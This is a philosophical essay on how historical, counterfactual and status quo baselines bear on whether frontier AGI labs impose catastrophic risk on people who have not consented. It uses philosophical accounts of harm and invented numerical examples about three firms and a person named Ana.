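# Who imposes AGI risk on whom: historical, counterfactual and status quo baselines

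## What is claimed when every AGI option is called unilateral

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Frontier labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI systems with the stated aim of reaching AGI. The heads of these companies do not deny that the work is dangerous. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström notes that the heads of all three signed an open letter on extinction risk from AI in May 2023, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk at 10 to 25%.

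If they are right, the danger falls on billions of people who have no part in the work, and it seems natural to say that the labs impose a risk on everybody else. But putting a person at risk means giving her a worse chance than she has in some other situation, which philosophers who write about harm call the baseline. The baseline might be her situation before the labs existed, her situation if they did not exist, or her situation today, and the choice can change who imposes what on whom. A more radical reply to the complaint against the labs is that it does not single them out, because a decision not to build AGI would also fix the future of billions of people who never agreed to it.

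### A driver who asks

Häggström's essay opens with you in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives. A canal bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship, and the annoyed driver offers to jump the gap. You work out that this would save five minutes, at a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The driver is reckless, but he at least asks you first, and you say no, as nearly anybody would.

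Häggström then considers the position of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, just before the company released GPT-5 in August 2025. As with the taxi, a possible benefit came with a chance of disaster, here that an AI would take control of the world from people and perhaps kill them all. Häggström lists three differences. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of disaster. The stakes are far larger on both sides, since the possible benefit far exceeds five minutes and eight billion lives may be at risk rather than four. And the driver asked, whereas Altman has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström thinks all three differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver.

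His point about asking is hard to dispute, but the stakes are less one-sided than he suggests, because the benefit grows along with the possible loss. How the two compare depends on what one thinks advanced AI could do for people.

One precedent is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Beforehand, the physicists of the Manhattan Project could not completely rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question, found ignition very unlikely, and ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The test went ahead and the atmosphere did not ignite. Physicists now know that it could not have, but those in charge did not know it then. They took a risk given the evidence they had, and the good outcome does not change that.

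People also differ in how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the name "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would tolerate for the sake of continued AI development, and gave his own as 2%. Häggström doesn't give his, but says it is far below the present danger, which he judges to be in the double digits. He also warns against applying such a figure to one release at a time. At 2% per release, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49%, so a few dozen releases that are each tolerable by Aaronson's standard would together make extinction more likely than survival. An estimate of how much risk an act imposes therefore has to specify whether the act is one release or the whole course of work.

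Häggström asks for collective consent rather than permission from every individual. In medicine, informed consent lets a patient refuse. Giving each of eight billion people that right over large engineering projects would amount to banning them, and would have stopped the technical progress that made the world richer. He cites Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that anything weaker than an individual right to refuse should not be called informed consent. Häggström therefore calls for elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters know the subject. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he sets the bar at a solid majority of the world's population. He says no such consent exists.

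*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an April 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, contains a harsher version of the complaint. Its short-sighted writer imagines a stranger who grabs him in an alley, drugs him and corrects his eyes with a laser. Even if he woke up seeing perfectly, he would have a grievance, because the stranger took the choice away from him. By this argument, promising that AGI will make everyone's life better does not answer the objection of people who did not ask for it. Yet the writer admits that nobody can hold a worldwide referendum on every invention. A commenter added that the same reasoning would make industrialisation an act of aggression, and that a policy based on it might have done more harm than good.

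### Doing nothing also has an outcome

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on how to make powerful AI safe, had been telling people that somebody would probably need to carry out a "pivotal act", a drastic step by a small group that stops everyone else from destroying the world with AGI. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022, posted as So8res), he reports that listeners objected to a small subset of humanity getting so much control over the future. Some raised the same objection to any attempt at building aligned AGI, meaning AGI that pursues the goals people intend it to pursue.

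In his reply, he says he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but he sees none and doubts that a committee would do well. He agrees with the objectors that a small group must not decide how the future goes, and compares locking in today's values to the ancient Romans locking in theirs. But he rejects the inference that "nobody should do anything", because "then the world ends ignominiously". He thinks those who happen to be in a position to end the danger should do so, then hand the question of what the future should look like to a process that lets people change their minds.

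A commenter on *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* doubted that last part. "There is no neutral procedure", he wrote, because each way of letting values develop favours some values, so picking one already leaves a mark. He did not think this was a big problem, but he thought Soares should admit it.

Soares's argument against inaction depends on a forecast. He argues that doing nothing ends in destruction because others are going to build AGI, and he thought failure to align it was by far the most likely outcome. If nobody were building AGI, doing nothing would not lead to destruction. Soares is also a critic of the labs, and in 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls on nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI.

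In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers a different kind of inaction. Soares fears inaction because somebody else will then build AGI, whereas Bostrom's worry applies most fully if nobody does. In a world that forgoes superintelligence, people go on dying of disease and old age. Bostrom therefore argues that the choice is not between "a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture", and compares it to a patient's choice about dangerous surgery.

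### The claim in premises

From these thoughts one can put together a general claim. It is a reconstruction, and neither Soares nor Bostrom should have to answer for it. It runs like this:

1. Every option concerning AGI, including not building it, settles the prospects of people who did not agree to it.
2. An act that settles people's prospects without their agreement is unilateral.
3. So every option concerning AGI is unilateral.
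4. What is true of every option cannot count against one of them in particular.
5. So being unilateral counts against no option in particular.

There are good reasons to accept the premise about prospects. Someone will object whatever happens, whether it is a man with a fatal illness who hoped for a cure, if the labs stop, or his neighbour who fears extinction, if they go on. A vote does not fully solve this, because someone must decide who votes, on what question, and what the labs may do in the meantime, and the losing side still has to live with the result. Häggström's own dilemma also supports the premise, since giving each person a veto would let whoever refuses first decide the outcome, and the people who wanted the project would not have agreed to that.

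But "settles" is a loose verb. It covers a firm that trains a dangerous model, a firm that gives up training one, a government that forbids the work by force, and perhaps even a citizen who never thought of building anything. These may not all do the same thing to the man with the illness.

The premise that defines "unilateral" is partly a matter of word choice. The word more commonly describes someone who acts alone. For example, Andrew Critch argues in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that humanity should not advocate for "unilateral actors" who would settle the course of AGI by themselves.

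The argument depends mostly on premise 4. A feature that all options share drops out of the comparison if an option either has it or lacks it, but it need not drop out if options can have more or less of it. Every way of driving through a town puts pedestrians at some risk, but that risk is still an objection to driving at 150 kilometres an hour. A critic of the labs can therefore grant that every option is unilateral and still hold that some options take much more from people than others do. To say how much an option takes, however, the critic needs a baseline to measure from.

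Suppose that, in the taxi case, one of your relatives is late for a concert and wants the driver to jump the bridge. If he waits, he decides for her without her agreement, and by premise 2 his waiting is as unilateral as his jumping would have been. Yet hardly anyone would say that he imposes a delay on her, or that he needs her permission to stay where he is. Waiting at a raised bridge is the default, and a driver has to justify departing from it.

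A baseline with that standing is a *privileged default*, meaning that anyone who departs from it owes others a justification and anyone who keeps to it does not. If a world without frontier labs is a privileged default, then the labs owe a justification that people who leave AGI alone do not, and the argument's conclusion fails even though every option is unilateral in the defined sense. Anyone defending the conclusion has to show that AGI is unlike the bridge. One way to try is to change the bridge case. If the car held a dying passenger and the hospital were on the far bank, it would be less obvious that the driver who waits owes nobody a justification.

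### Three baselines and three firms

The *historical baseline* is a person's situation at a stated time before the act. The *counterfactual baseline* is the situation she would have been in if nobody had done the act. The *status quo baseline* is how things stand now, which can mean either the present state held fixed or the present course continued. An *imposed risk* is a worsening of someone's chances, relative to a baseline, that results from someone else's act and that she did not agree to.

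The taxi case is easy because the historical, counterfactual and status quo baselines all give the same answer. Your chance of dying on this stretch of road was close to zero a minute before the bridge began to lift, it will be close to zero if the driver stays put, and it is close to zero now, with the car standing at the water's edge. Measured from any of these baselines, the jump adds about one percentage point.

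For AGI, the baselines give different results, and an invented example can show by how much. Three firms, A, B and C, work towards AGI, and A is the careful one. Ana has nothing to do with any of them, and nobody has asked her opinion. The table gives her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe within twenty years.

| Situation | Ana's 20-year chance of dying in an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Before any of the firms started | 1% |
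| All three carry on | 10% |
| Only A stops | 11% |
| All three stop | 2% |

All four numbers are assumptions made for the example, not estimates of the real risk. A reader who thinks they are far too high or too low can change them, and the example will still work as long as their order stays the same.

These figures could arise as follows. The 1% is the chance that someone else would have built something deadly even if the three firms had never opened. If all three stop, the risk is 2% rather than 1%, because others can still use their methods and some of their models. If only A stops, its engineers and customers move to B and C, which are less careful, so Ana ends up slightly worse off even though one fewer firm is at work.

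With all three firms at work, Ana's chance of dying this way is nine points higher than it was before they started, eight points higher than if they all stopped, and one point lower than if only A stopped. A's managers could cite the last figure to Ana, she could cite the first to them, and both figures would be correct.

The table counts only deaths in AI catastrophes. None of its four rows includes the chance that Ana dies in those twenty years of a cancer that a successful AGI would have taught doctors to cure.

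## The historical baseline: how people stood before the labs

When Ana complains that the three firms raised her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe from 1% to 10%, she is comparing her situation with her own past. Many everyday complaints make the same comparison. A man bitten by his neighbour's dog can point to a wound he did not have that morning, without any theory about how his day would otherwise have gone.

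In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Daniel Immerman calls the idea behind such complaints the simple temporal account, on which an act harms you if and only if it leaves you worse off than before. He thinks its main attraction is that it avoids counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if something had been different, which have caused philosophers trouble in other fields. This makes the account attractive for AI, since nobody can observe a world in which the labs never opened.

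### A patient who declines under treatment

Immerman nevertheless rejects the simple account, because of a case he names Slow Decline. A patient's disease makes him feel worse and worse. His doctor treats him, and he keeps declining, but more slowly than he would have without the treatment. He is worse off afterwards than before, so by the simple account the doctor has harmed him, when in fact the disease harmed him and the treatment helped. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the disease from those of the treatment. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing patients who get a treatment with patients who don't.

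A similar case can arise with AI. Suppose chips get cheaper every year and knowledge of how to train models spreads, so the danger grows whatever any one organisation does. A fourth organisation, D, opens and only finds and repairs dangerous flaws in the other firms' models. In D's first year, Ana's risk rises from 10% to 11%, but it would have risen to 12% without D. On the simple account, D has harmed her.

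Charlotte Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends the comparison with the past against an almost identical case, in which a drug slightly slows the deterioration of a terminally ill patient. She distinguishes suffering a harm from being harmed by somebody. The patient does suffer a harm, Unruh argues, because her health is failing. The doctor does not harm her, and a theory of what it is to suffer harm does not imply otherwise. To harm someone, a person must also stand in the right relation to the harm she suffers, and the doctor does not.

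In *What it means for an event to harm*, Yan Kai Zhou (2024) defines an event as harming a person if and only if it *causes* her to be worse off than before. The treatment does not cause the decline, so it harms nobody, and Immerman accepts that a causal version of the temporal account escapes Slow Decline. The causal version also clears D.

The drawback is that one now has to know what caused what. Zhou deliberately ties his account to no theory of causation and relies on common-sense judgments, which are good enough for a doctor and a disease but less helpful for three firms that hire one another's engineers and copy one another's methods. To find out how many of Ana's nine points firm A caused, it is natural to ask what her risk would have been without A, but the historical baseline was supposed to make that kind of question unnecessary.

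### Two fires and a cancelled pageant

Stephen Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, gives the fullest argument for accepting this. He argues against the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who holds that A harms B only if B ends up worse off than he would have been had A acted differently. Perry thinks this test misses some harms and counts some things as harms that aren't.

Feinberg's test misses harms when something else was about to do the same damage. Perry adapts a 1927 Wisconsin case, *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, in which two fires joined and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. In his variant, A's fire destroys B's house and uses up the fuel in the path of another fire, which would otherwise have reached the house at exactly the same moment. B is never worse off than he would have been without A's fire, so by Feinberg's test A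 has not harmed him. Perry thinks this is plainly wrong, because A burned B's house down.

The counterfactual test does not distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them, so it counts some harmless acts as harms. Unruh borrows an example from the philosopher Duncan Purves in which Batman means to give Robin some golf clubs, tries them out and keeps them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had never tried them, but nobody has harmed him. A comparison with Robin's past gives the right answer, because he had no golf clubs to begin with and is no worse off without them.

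This second reason matters a great deal for AGI because it distinguishes building from not building. If the three firms closed tomorrow, a man with a fatal illness who had hoped for a cure would miss out on a benefit, but he would be no worse off than he was before they opened. If they carry on and a catastrophe follows, they take away something he had. Someone who accepts Perry's view therefore has a reason to deny that the two choices are equivalent, at least in terms of harm.

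The difference is less clear-cut than this, because Perry counts losing an opportunity as being made worse off. In Feinberg's example, kidnappers keep a contestant from a beauty pageant she would have won. She is no poorer than before, but Perry replies that she has lost the option of entering, which she did have. He is less sure what to say if the organiser cancels the pageant for sound financial reasons. A firm that ends its own project resembles the organiser. A government that forbids the work by force takes an option away from researchers who were free to pursue it, although their patients still lose nothing they already had.

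Perry holds that harm requires a worsening, but that not every worsening is a harm. Zhou, in *What it means to suffer harm*, goes further and holds that suffering harm is the same thing as becoming worse off than one was before.

Perry also separates harm from compensation. If lightning would have burned the house down a few moments later, A has still harmed the owner, but Perry thinks it reasonable that A need not pay for the house, though he admits that his justification doesn't satisfy him. Where somebody else had wrongfully set the other fire, the court in *Kingston* held that A would owe the full amount, because it would be unjust to let one wrongdoer escape liability by pointing to another, and Perry agrees. By this reasoning, firm A cannot refute Ana's complaint by pointing to B and C. Their conduct bears only on what A owes her, and it does not reduce that amount if they are doing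 wrong.

### The skinned knee

Immerman's second case, Near Accident, is aimed at the causal version. A distracted driver is about to run you over as you cross a road. A passer-by pushes you out of the way, and you fall and skin your knee. You are worse off than you were a moment ago, and the passer-by caused it, so Zhou's definition implies that the push harmed you. Immerman thinks that, all things considered, it did not, because it saved your life. He concludes that a baseline has to take into account what others were about to do, and his own proposal compares you with how you would have fared if the person who acted had done nothing to you.

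This dispute is partly about what "harm" means. Immerman asks about harm on balance, while Zhou defines harm in some respect and notes that one can build an account of overall harm from it. The push did make you worse off with respect to your knee. Unruh likewise allows that a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal suffers a harm, even if the goal leaves her better off overall.

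Perry argues for keeping the two apart using the case of a rescuer who can save a man's life only by breaking his arm. Feinberg had weighed the broken arm against the saved life and concluded that there was no harm. Perry denies that health, freedom of movement, dignity, privacy and property all reduce to one underlying interest that would let us add and subtract them this way. In his view, the rescuer harmed the man's arm, and saving his life justified it.

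This affects what a lab has to justify. A lab that defends itself by saying that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first is claiming to be like the passer-by who pushes. If the claim is true, Immerman's reasoning implies that the lab may not have harmed Ana at all. Perry's implies that the lab has done something that needs a justification, and others can check whether there really was a car and whether a gentler push would have been enough. The car in Near Accident is in plain view, but in the case of AGI it is the lab's own forecast about its rivals, and the lab has an interest in going ahead. Perry's description seems better suited to that situation because it requires the lab to justify itself whether or not the forecast is right.

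### Worse off, or in more danger

The cases so far involve wounds, a burnt house and a lost contest, but Ana has suffered nothing similar. No AI catastrophe has happened, and in the example her health and property are the same as before the firms opened. If "before" refers to her *condition*, the firms have not made her worse off, but her complaint is about her *prospects*.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a person's chances of good or ill are part of how well off she is now. Unruh uses this idea to answer an objection about death. In *Unruh's Hybrid Account of Harm* (2023), Carlson, Johansson and Risberg had pointed out that the dead have no level of well-being, so a murdered man is not worse off than before. One of Unruh's replies, in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (2024), is that he loses the prospect of continued life, and that a flourishing life about to end is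 worse than one that will go on. If that is right, a flourishing life with a 10% chance of ending early is presumably a little worse than one with a 1% chance, and Ana is already worse off.

In *Harm*, Michael Rabenberg (2015) rejects Thomson's idea on three grounds. First, he argues, it would imply that anyone prevented from receiving a benefit has been harmed, which is the mistake the historical comparison was meant to avoid. Second, a person who is as well off as possible has no chance of becoming better off, so a chance of improvement cannot be part of being well off. Third, people want a good chance of something because they want the thing itself. The first two arguments concern chances of improvement, so they do not apply to Ana, who fears losing what she has. The third does apply to her, since she wants a low risk of death because she wants to live.

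Thomas Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), argues that a risk does not harm the person exposed to it if the harm never happens and he never learns of the risk. Rowe is responding to the legal scholar Claire Finkelstein, among others, who holds that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and that imposing such a risk on someone therefore lowers his welfare. In Rowe's example, Adam sits on a park bench while Beth, unknown to him, runs a twenty-ball lottery machine that will fire a gun at him if it draws number 13.

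If the risk is a harm, Rowe asks, when does the harm happen? Building the machine creates no risk until Beth switches it on. Once the balls are tumbling, someone who could predict the draw perfectly might know that 13 will not come up, and would then pay nothing on Adam's behalf to remove the risk. When the ball drops, no chance remains. Rowe still thinks Beth acts wrongly. The appeal to a perfect predictor is open to doubt, because people who buy safety never have one. Rowe answers that a risk that depends on ignorance exists only in somebody's mind and so cannot set back Adam's interests.

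Perry reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He holds that people have a basic interest in not being injured, and a further interest, derived from it, in others not exposing them to injury. He thinks that acting against the derived interest alone is not harm, but that a person can still have a right that others respect it. So if Perry and Rowe are right, the labs have not harmed Ana merely by endangering her, but they may still have wronged her. Imposing a risk can require justification whether or not it is also a harm.

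When the historical baseline is applied to Ana's prospects rather than her condition, however, it depends on a counterfactual. A doctor could have recorded her past condition, but her past prospects were a forecast, which depends on what the forecaster assumes. The 1% is her chance of dying if none of the firms ever opened. A forecaster who had known, the day before the first firm opened, that all three were coming would have put her chance near 10%.

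### Which day counts as "before"

Suppose, again with invented figures, that B opened first and raised Ana's risk from 1% to 4%, C followed and raised it to 7%, and A, the careful firm, came last and raised it to 10%. A is now planning a training run that will add a tenth of a point. Ana's risk could have been 7% before A opened and still be 11% if A stopped now, because A has since trained engineers and developed methods that would pass to B and C.

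| "Before" is the day before... | Ana's risk then | Rise by the end of A's next run |
|---|---|---|
| B, the first firm, opened | 1% | 9.1 points |
| A, the last firm, opened | 7% | 3.1 points |
| A's next training run | 10% | 0.1 points |

The same problem arises with the real labs. Google DeepMind's predecessor was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so a baseline set just before Anthropic's founding already includes OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic were each founded partly in reaction to an earlier lab.

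Unruh offers some help with choosing a date. She considers Cesar, whose well-being is 0. A pill raises it to 10 for a while, after which it settles at 1. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg object that her account implies that Cesar is harmed when the effect wears off, since he drops from 10 to 1. Unruh accepts this but adds that temporal harm is always relative to some earlier time, and that the right time can vary. Usually it is the moment just before the bad state begins. But Cesar is deciding whether to take the pill, so for him it is the moment before he takes it, and compared with that he gains.

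The right baseline date depends on which act is being judged. For the run, it is the day before the run; for A's existence, the day before A opened; and for the industry as a whole, the day before B opened, although no single firm did everything the industry did. All three figures in the table are correct, and which one matters depends on the act in question.

Some baselines can still be ruled out. Ninety training runs that each added a tenth of a percentage point would raise Ana's risk from 1% to 10%, yet someone who always compared with the day before would find each run trivial. Häggström found the same problem with judging releases one at a time. Immerman's discussion of disease suggests a remedy. He argues that a fair comparison holds *external* factors constant, and that an illness caused by a treatment is not external to it. Likewise, A cannot count the three points it added as background.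 It is more reasonable to count the six points that B and C added before A existed as background for A, though not for B and C.

An early date raises a different problem, because roughly a quarter of the people now alive were born after 2010. A ten-year-old has faced the risk from the labs all her life, so she has no earlier, safer period to compare with. Unruh meets the same problem in a patient who was born with a painful condition and has never been better off. The temporal account implies that he suffers no harm. Unruh finds this so implausible that she replaces the pure account with a hybrid one, on which a person suffers harm if she is either worse off than before or simply badly off. The hybrid account covers the patient but not the ten-year-old, who is healthy and happy but faces a 10% chance of an early death.

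Perry struggles with a related case, in which someone injures a woman before she conceives and the injury later stops her fetus from developing two arms. He suggests, very tentatively, that the injury thwarts a natural potential, but warns that almost any loss could be described as the loss of some potential. Judging by dates alone would mean that the labs have put a grandmother at risk but not her granddaughter, who faces the same danger and has longer to live. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that Ana's objection to the labs does not depend on her having existed before them.

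### Risk above the background

One can avoid picking a day by counting as imposed only the risk above what people face anyway. For human extinction, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated an upper limit on the natural risk in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). They reasoned from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 87,000 chance of ending the species each year, the chance of surviving that long would be about 10%. If the annual chance were 1 in 14,000, it would be less than one in a million. They concluded that the natural rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000.

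These figures are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower. Over twenty years, a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year comes to about 0.023%. If the catastrophes in Ana's example are all extinctions, the nine percentage points of risk that the firms added are about 400 times that.

In its 1986 safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used background risk for a different purpose, to set how much extra risk is acceptable. An average person's risk of prompt death from an accident at a nearby nuclear reactor should not exceed 0.1% of their total risk of prompt death from other accidents that Americans are generally exposed to. Accidents killed very roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal came to about 5 in 10 million a year, or 1 in 100,000 over twenty years. Ana's nine percentage points are 9,000 times that twenty-year figure.

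The extinction figure covers only natural causes, not nuclear war, while the commission's figure includes car crashes and industrial accidents, which other people cause. Including risks from other people makes little difference for reactors, but it would for AI. If Ana's background is the 1% she faced without the firms, a 0.1% rule allows a newcomer to add a thousandth of a percentage point. If the danger from existing firms also counts as background, the rule allows a hundredth, and the more reckless those firms are, the more the newcomer may add. A natural background avoids this problem because no firm can raise it, and it works for both the grandmother and the granddaughter.

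Neither figure reflects what people get in return for the added risk or what they would use in place of the technology. The commission addressed the second point by asking, alongside its numerical goals, that the risks of nuclear power be comparable to or lower than those of generating electricity by viable competing technologies.

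## The counterfactual baseline: what would have happened without one lab's work

The counterfactual baseline compares an activity with what would have happened without it. For a reactor, that is the coal plant people would otherwise run. Ana can ask what would have happened without firm A's work, and its managers can reply that her risk would rise from 10% to 11% if A alone stopped.

### The most widely held account

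Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls the account behind this reply probably the most widely held one. In its standard form, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred, and benefits her if and only if she would have been worse off. Nathan Hanna (2016), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, specifies that the comparison is with the closest possible world in which the event doesn't occur, meaning the world most like the actual one apart from the event's absence.

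The account is simple, and it explains why death is usually bad for the person who dies. Someone killed in an accident tomorrow loses the good years she would otherwise have had, and we can see this without assigning the dead a level of well-being. The account also correctly implies that treatment benefits the patient who declines under it, since he would have declined faster without it.

If the comparison covers Ana's chances as well as her condition, A imposes no risk on her and benefits her by one percentage point.

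On this account, however, a lab can also harm people by stopping. Hanna imagines a thief stealing medicine on its way to a patient who will die without it. The thief takes nothing she ever had, but he plainly harms her, because she would otherwise have lived. If A was going to find a cure and closes instead, the man with the fatal illness can make the same complaint. He had no such complaint on the historical baseline, but on the counterfactual one his complaint has the same form as Ana's complaint against building.

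This doesn't mean that everyone who fails to build AGI harms the sick man. Hanna notes that the account applies to events, and that not benefiting someone need not be an event. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. Without that decision, he might have forgotten the idea, so the decision need not have left Robin worse off. Closing a working laboratory is different, because the work would otherwise have continued. A citizen who never thought of building AGI has done nothing like this to the sick man.

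### The coach who would have done worse

The account's best-known difficulty is *preemption*, in which an act causes a bad result, but without the act something else would have caused the same result or a worse one. *Harming In Context* (Norcross, 2005) introduced the most discussed example, whose villain is named after Bobby Knight, an American basketball coach famous for his temper. In Hanna's shorter version of the invented story, a philosopher called Phil says something that Knight takes as a slight, and Knight chokes him. Knight has been learning to manage his anger, and if he had not applied what he learned, he would have dismembered Phil.

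Phil would have been worse off if Knight hadn't choked him, so the standard account implies that the choking didn't harm him and even benefited him. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends a version of the standard account against Norcross but concedes that this result is preposterous. He also reports Norcross's general point that the more vicious an attacker is, the more often his attacks will count as benefits, because the closest alternative is a worse attack.

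A company could exploit a baseline set by what it would otherwise have done. Suppose it releases a dangerous model after half the usual tests, and its managers would have skipped the tests altogether if one engineer had not protested. By that baseline, the release makes the public safer, but nobody would accept this as a defence.

Hanna keeps the standard account for mere events, such as a heart attack, but proposes a different comparison for free acts. Knight acted freely, so he could have refrained from hurting Phil. Hanna therefore compares what happened with the closest world in which Knight does not freely perform an act of that *type*. She sorts acts into types by the agent's fundamental intention, the one needed to explain both what he did and what he would have done instead. Knight's was to hurt Phil, and choking and dismembering are two ways of doing that. In the closest world where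 Knight does not freely try to hurt Phil, Phil is fine, so the choking harmed him.

Hanna accepts that Knight benefited Phil by choking him if rage had left Knight so little control that this was the only way to stop himself from dismembering Phil. In a related case, Knight kicks Phil because he will otherwise steal Phil's savings. Hanna says that if this is just a matter of what Knight is willing to do, his fundamental intention is to kick or steal, and the kick harms Phil. The same distinction matters for a firm that pleads necessity. A's managers might say that they had to release the half-tested model because their investors would otherwise have pushed through an untested one. Whether that excuses them depends on whether they had lost control or were merely unwilling to give up the release.

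Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, objects that people can do damage from many different intentions. Suppose Knight deludedly believes that beating people with a baseball bat makes them better people. Had he not wanted to hurt Phil, he would have beaten him with the bat to improve him, which would have been worse than choking him. Hanna's rule then implies that the choking did not harm Phil, although it crushed his throat. The rule is also hard to apply to firm A, which doesn't intend to hurt anyone. If the firm's fundamental intention is to build AGI, the comparison is with a world in which it doesn't try. If its fundamental intention is to make money, the comparison is with whatever its founders would have done if they had not wanted to get rich.

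### Compared with being left alone

Immerman's own solution is the *worse than nothing* account, under which someone's act harms you if and only if it leaves you worse off than if that person had done nothing to you. Knight's intentions and other plans don't matter. If he had done nothing to Phil, Phil would have gone about his business in peace.

Immerman supports this account by arguing that a good baseline should hold external factors fixed and replace the act with a neutral one, meaning one that neither helps nor harms. Dismembering Phil is not neutral, and measuring from it makes a lesser attack look like a favour. A baseline that isn't neutral can also make a kind act look harmful. In Immerman's example, he cheers up a sad friend with kind words, but he would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which she would have enjoyed more. The standard account implies that his kind words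 harmed her. Immerman considers defining a neutral act as one that fulfils the agent's moral duties and no more, but he prefers to describe it as leaving the other person alone, which doesn't depend on morality.

On this account, A's half-tested release harms Ana if she would have been safer had A released nothing. The account also restores a difference between building and closing, because if A closes, the sick man is no worse off than if A had done nothing to him. A has failed to benefit him but has not harmed him. Immerman doesn't think that failing to benefit someone is always excusable. Someone who walks past a drowning child because he doesn't care does something far worse than someone who accidentally steps on a stranger's foot, though only the second harms anybody. So the sick man could still argue that A ought to continue its work.

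A's main defence survives the change of account. If A did nothing, B and C would carry on and Ana's risk would be 11%. That worse alternative comes from other people, as in Near Accident, where a passer-by pushes you over and saves you from someone else's car. In the Knight story, Knight himself would have done the worse thing to Phil. Critics who answer A with that story are therefore using the wrong case, at least if B and C relate to A as the driver relates to the passer-by.

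Immerman accepts some uncomfortable results in cases like this. In one, rival mafia organisations each order a member to kill a politician, Paul, and one of them kills him knowing that the other would otherwise have done it. Immerman's account implies that the killing didn't harm Paul. He admits that this may seem wrong, but argues that rival accounts do no better. He compares the case with that of a rescuer who pushes a pedestrian away from one car and accidentally into the path of another, and finds it hard to see how only one of the cases could involve harm.

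Paul would probably not be persuaded, and A resembles the gunman in that it does the same kind of work as its rivals. But A has a better case than the gunman, because Paul dies either way, whereas Ana's risk is lower with A at work. Even so, it is possible to benefit someone and still treat her badly. In another of Immerman's examples, a driver finds a stranded motorist freezing to death and saves him, but only in return for an enormous sum. The driver behaves badly even though the motorist ends up better off.

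### Stopping, pausing and never having started

"If A had done nothing" can mean that A was present but inactive, or that A was never there. Eggleston distinguishes these two comparisons and defends both. Norcross (2025) replies in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* that they can conflict, using a case with a hundred buttons.

Norcross imagines an agent who stumbles on a sadistic experiment and gets control of the buttons. If she presses none, a victim suffers agony. Button 99 makes the agony very slightly milder, and each lower button makes it a little milder again, down to button 0, which spares him completely. She presses 99. Norcross then adds a bystander who would have pressed 0 if she had not been there, but who leaves when he sees somebody already at the controls. The same act, with the same result, therefore benefits the victim compared with her doing nothing and harms him badly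 compared with her absence.

A firm can be missing in the same two ways, and it can also close after it has opened. Ana's 11% assumes that A shuts down and its engineers and customers move to B and C. A could instead stop training new models but keep its engineers on the payroll, so that fewer of them go to less careful firms. Suppose Ana's risk would then be 9%. A's continued work adds one percentage point to her risk compared with pausing, but removes one compared with closing. A lab that claims stopping would make things worse may therefore be right about going bankrupt and wrong about pausing. Immerman doesn't settle exactly what counts as doing nothing, and for a company with hundreds of employees, the details can decide whether it counts as harming anyone.

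### When A's rivals are partly A's own doing

Comparison with a world in which A never opened is a problem for A's defence, which treats the danger from B and C as external, like the disease in Slow Decline. The disease counts as external because the treatment didn't cause it and it would have persisted without the treatment. The danger from B and C may meet neither condition.

In another version of the three-firm story, A opened first instead of last. It showed that the methods work and that customers would pay, which led investors who had ignored the field to fund B and C. If A had never opened, B and C would have started later and smaller, and Ana's risk today would be 6%. Her actual risk is still 10%, and it would still be 11% if A closed now.

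| What A is compared with | Ana's risk in that case | Difference made by A, given her actual 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A closes now | 11% | 1 point lower |
| A never opened | 6% | 4 points higher |

Five points of the 11% risk now exist only because A entered the field. By staying in business, A removes one of them, which leaves Ana four points worse off than if A had never opened. The other six points would have existed anyway, so they remain an external factor for A.

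A's effect on its rivals matters even if A only sped them up rather than creating them. Suppose dangerous systems would have appeared in year 15 of Ana's twenty years without A, but appear in year 10 with it. She then faces them for ten years instead of five, and researchers have five fewer years to learn how to make them safe.

Immerman mentions a case in which a man poisons your drink, thinks better of it and knocks the glass out of your hand, startling and slightly injuring you. Immerman holds that knocking the glass away benefits you, because it preempts what the man's former self had set in motion. But the man's actions as a whole have not benefited you, since you would have no injury if he had left you and your drink alone. Immerman similarly distinguishes between Batman taking back golf clubs he gave Robin and the giving and taking as a whole.

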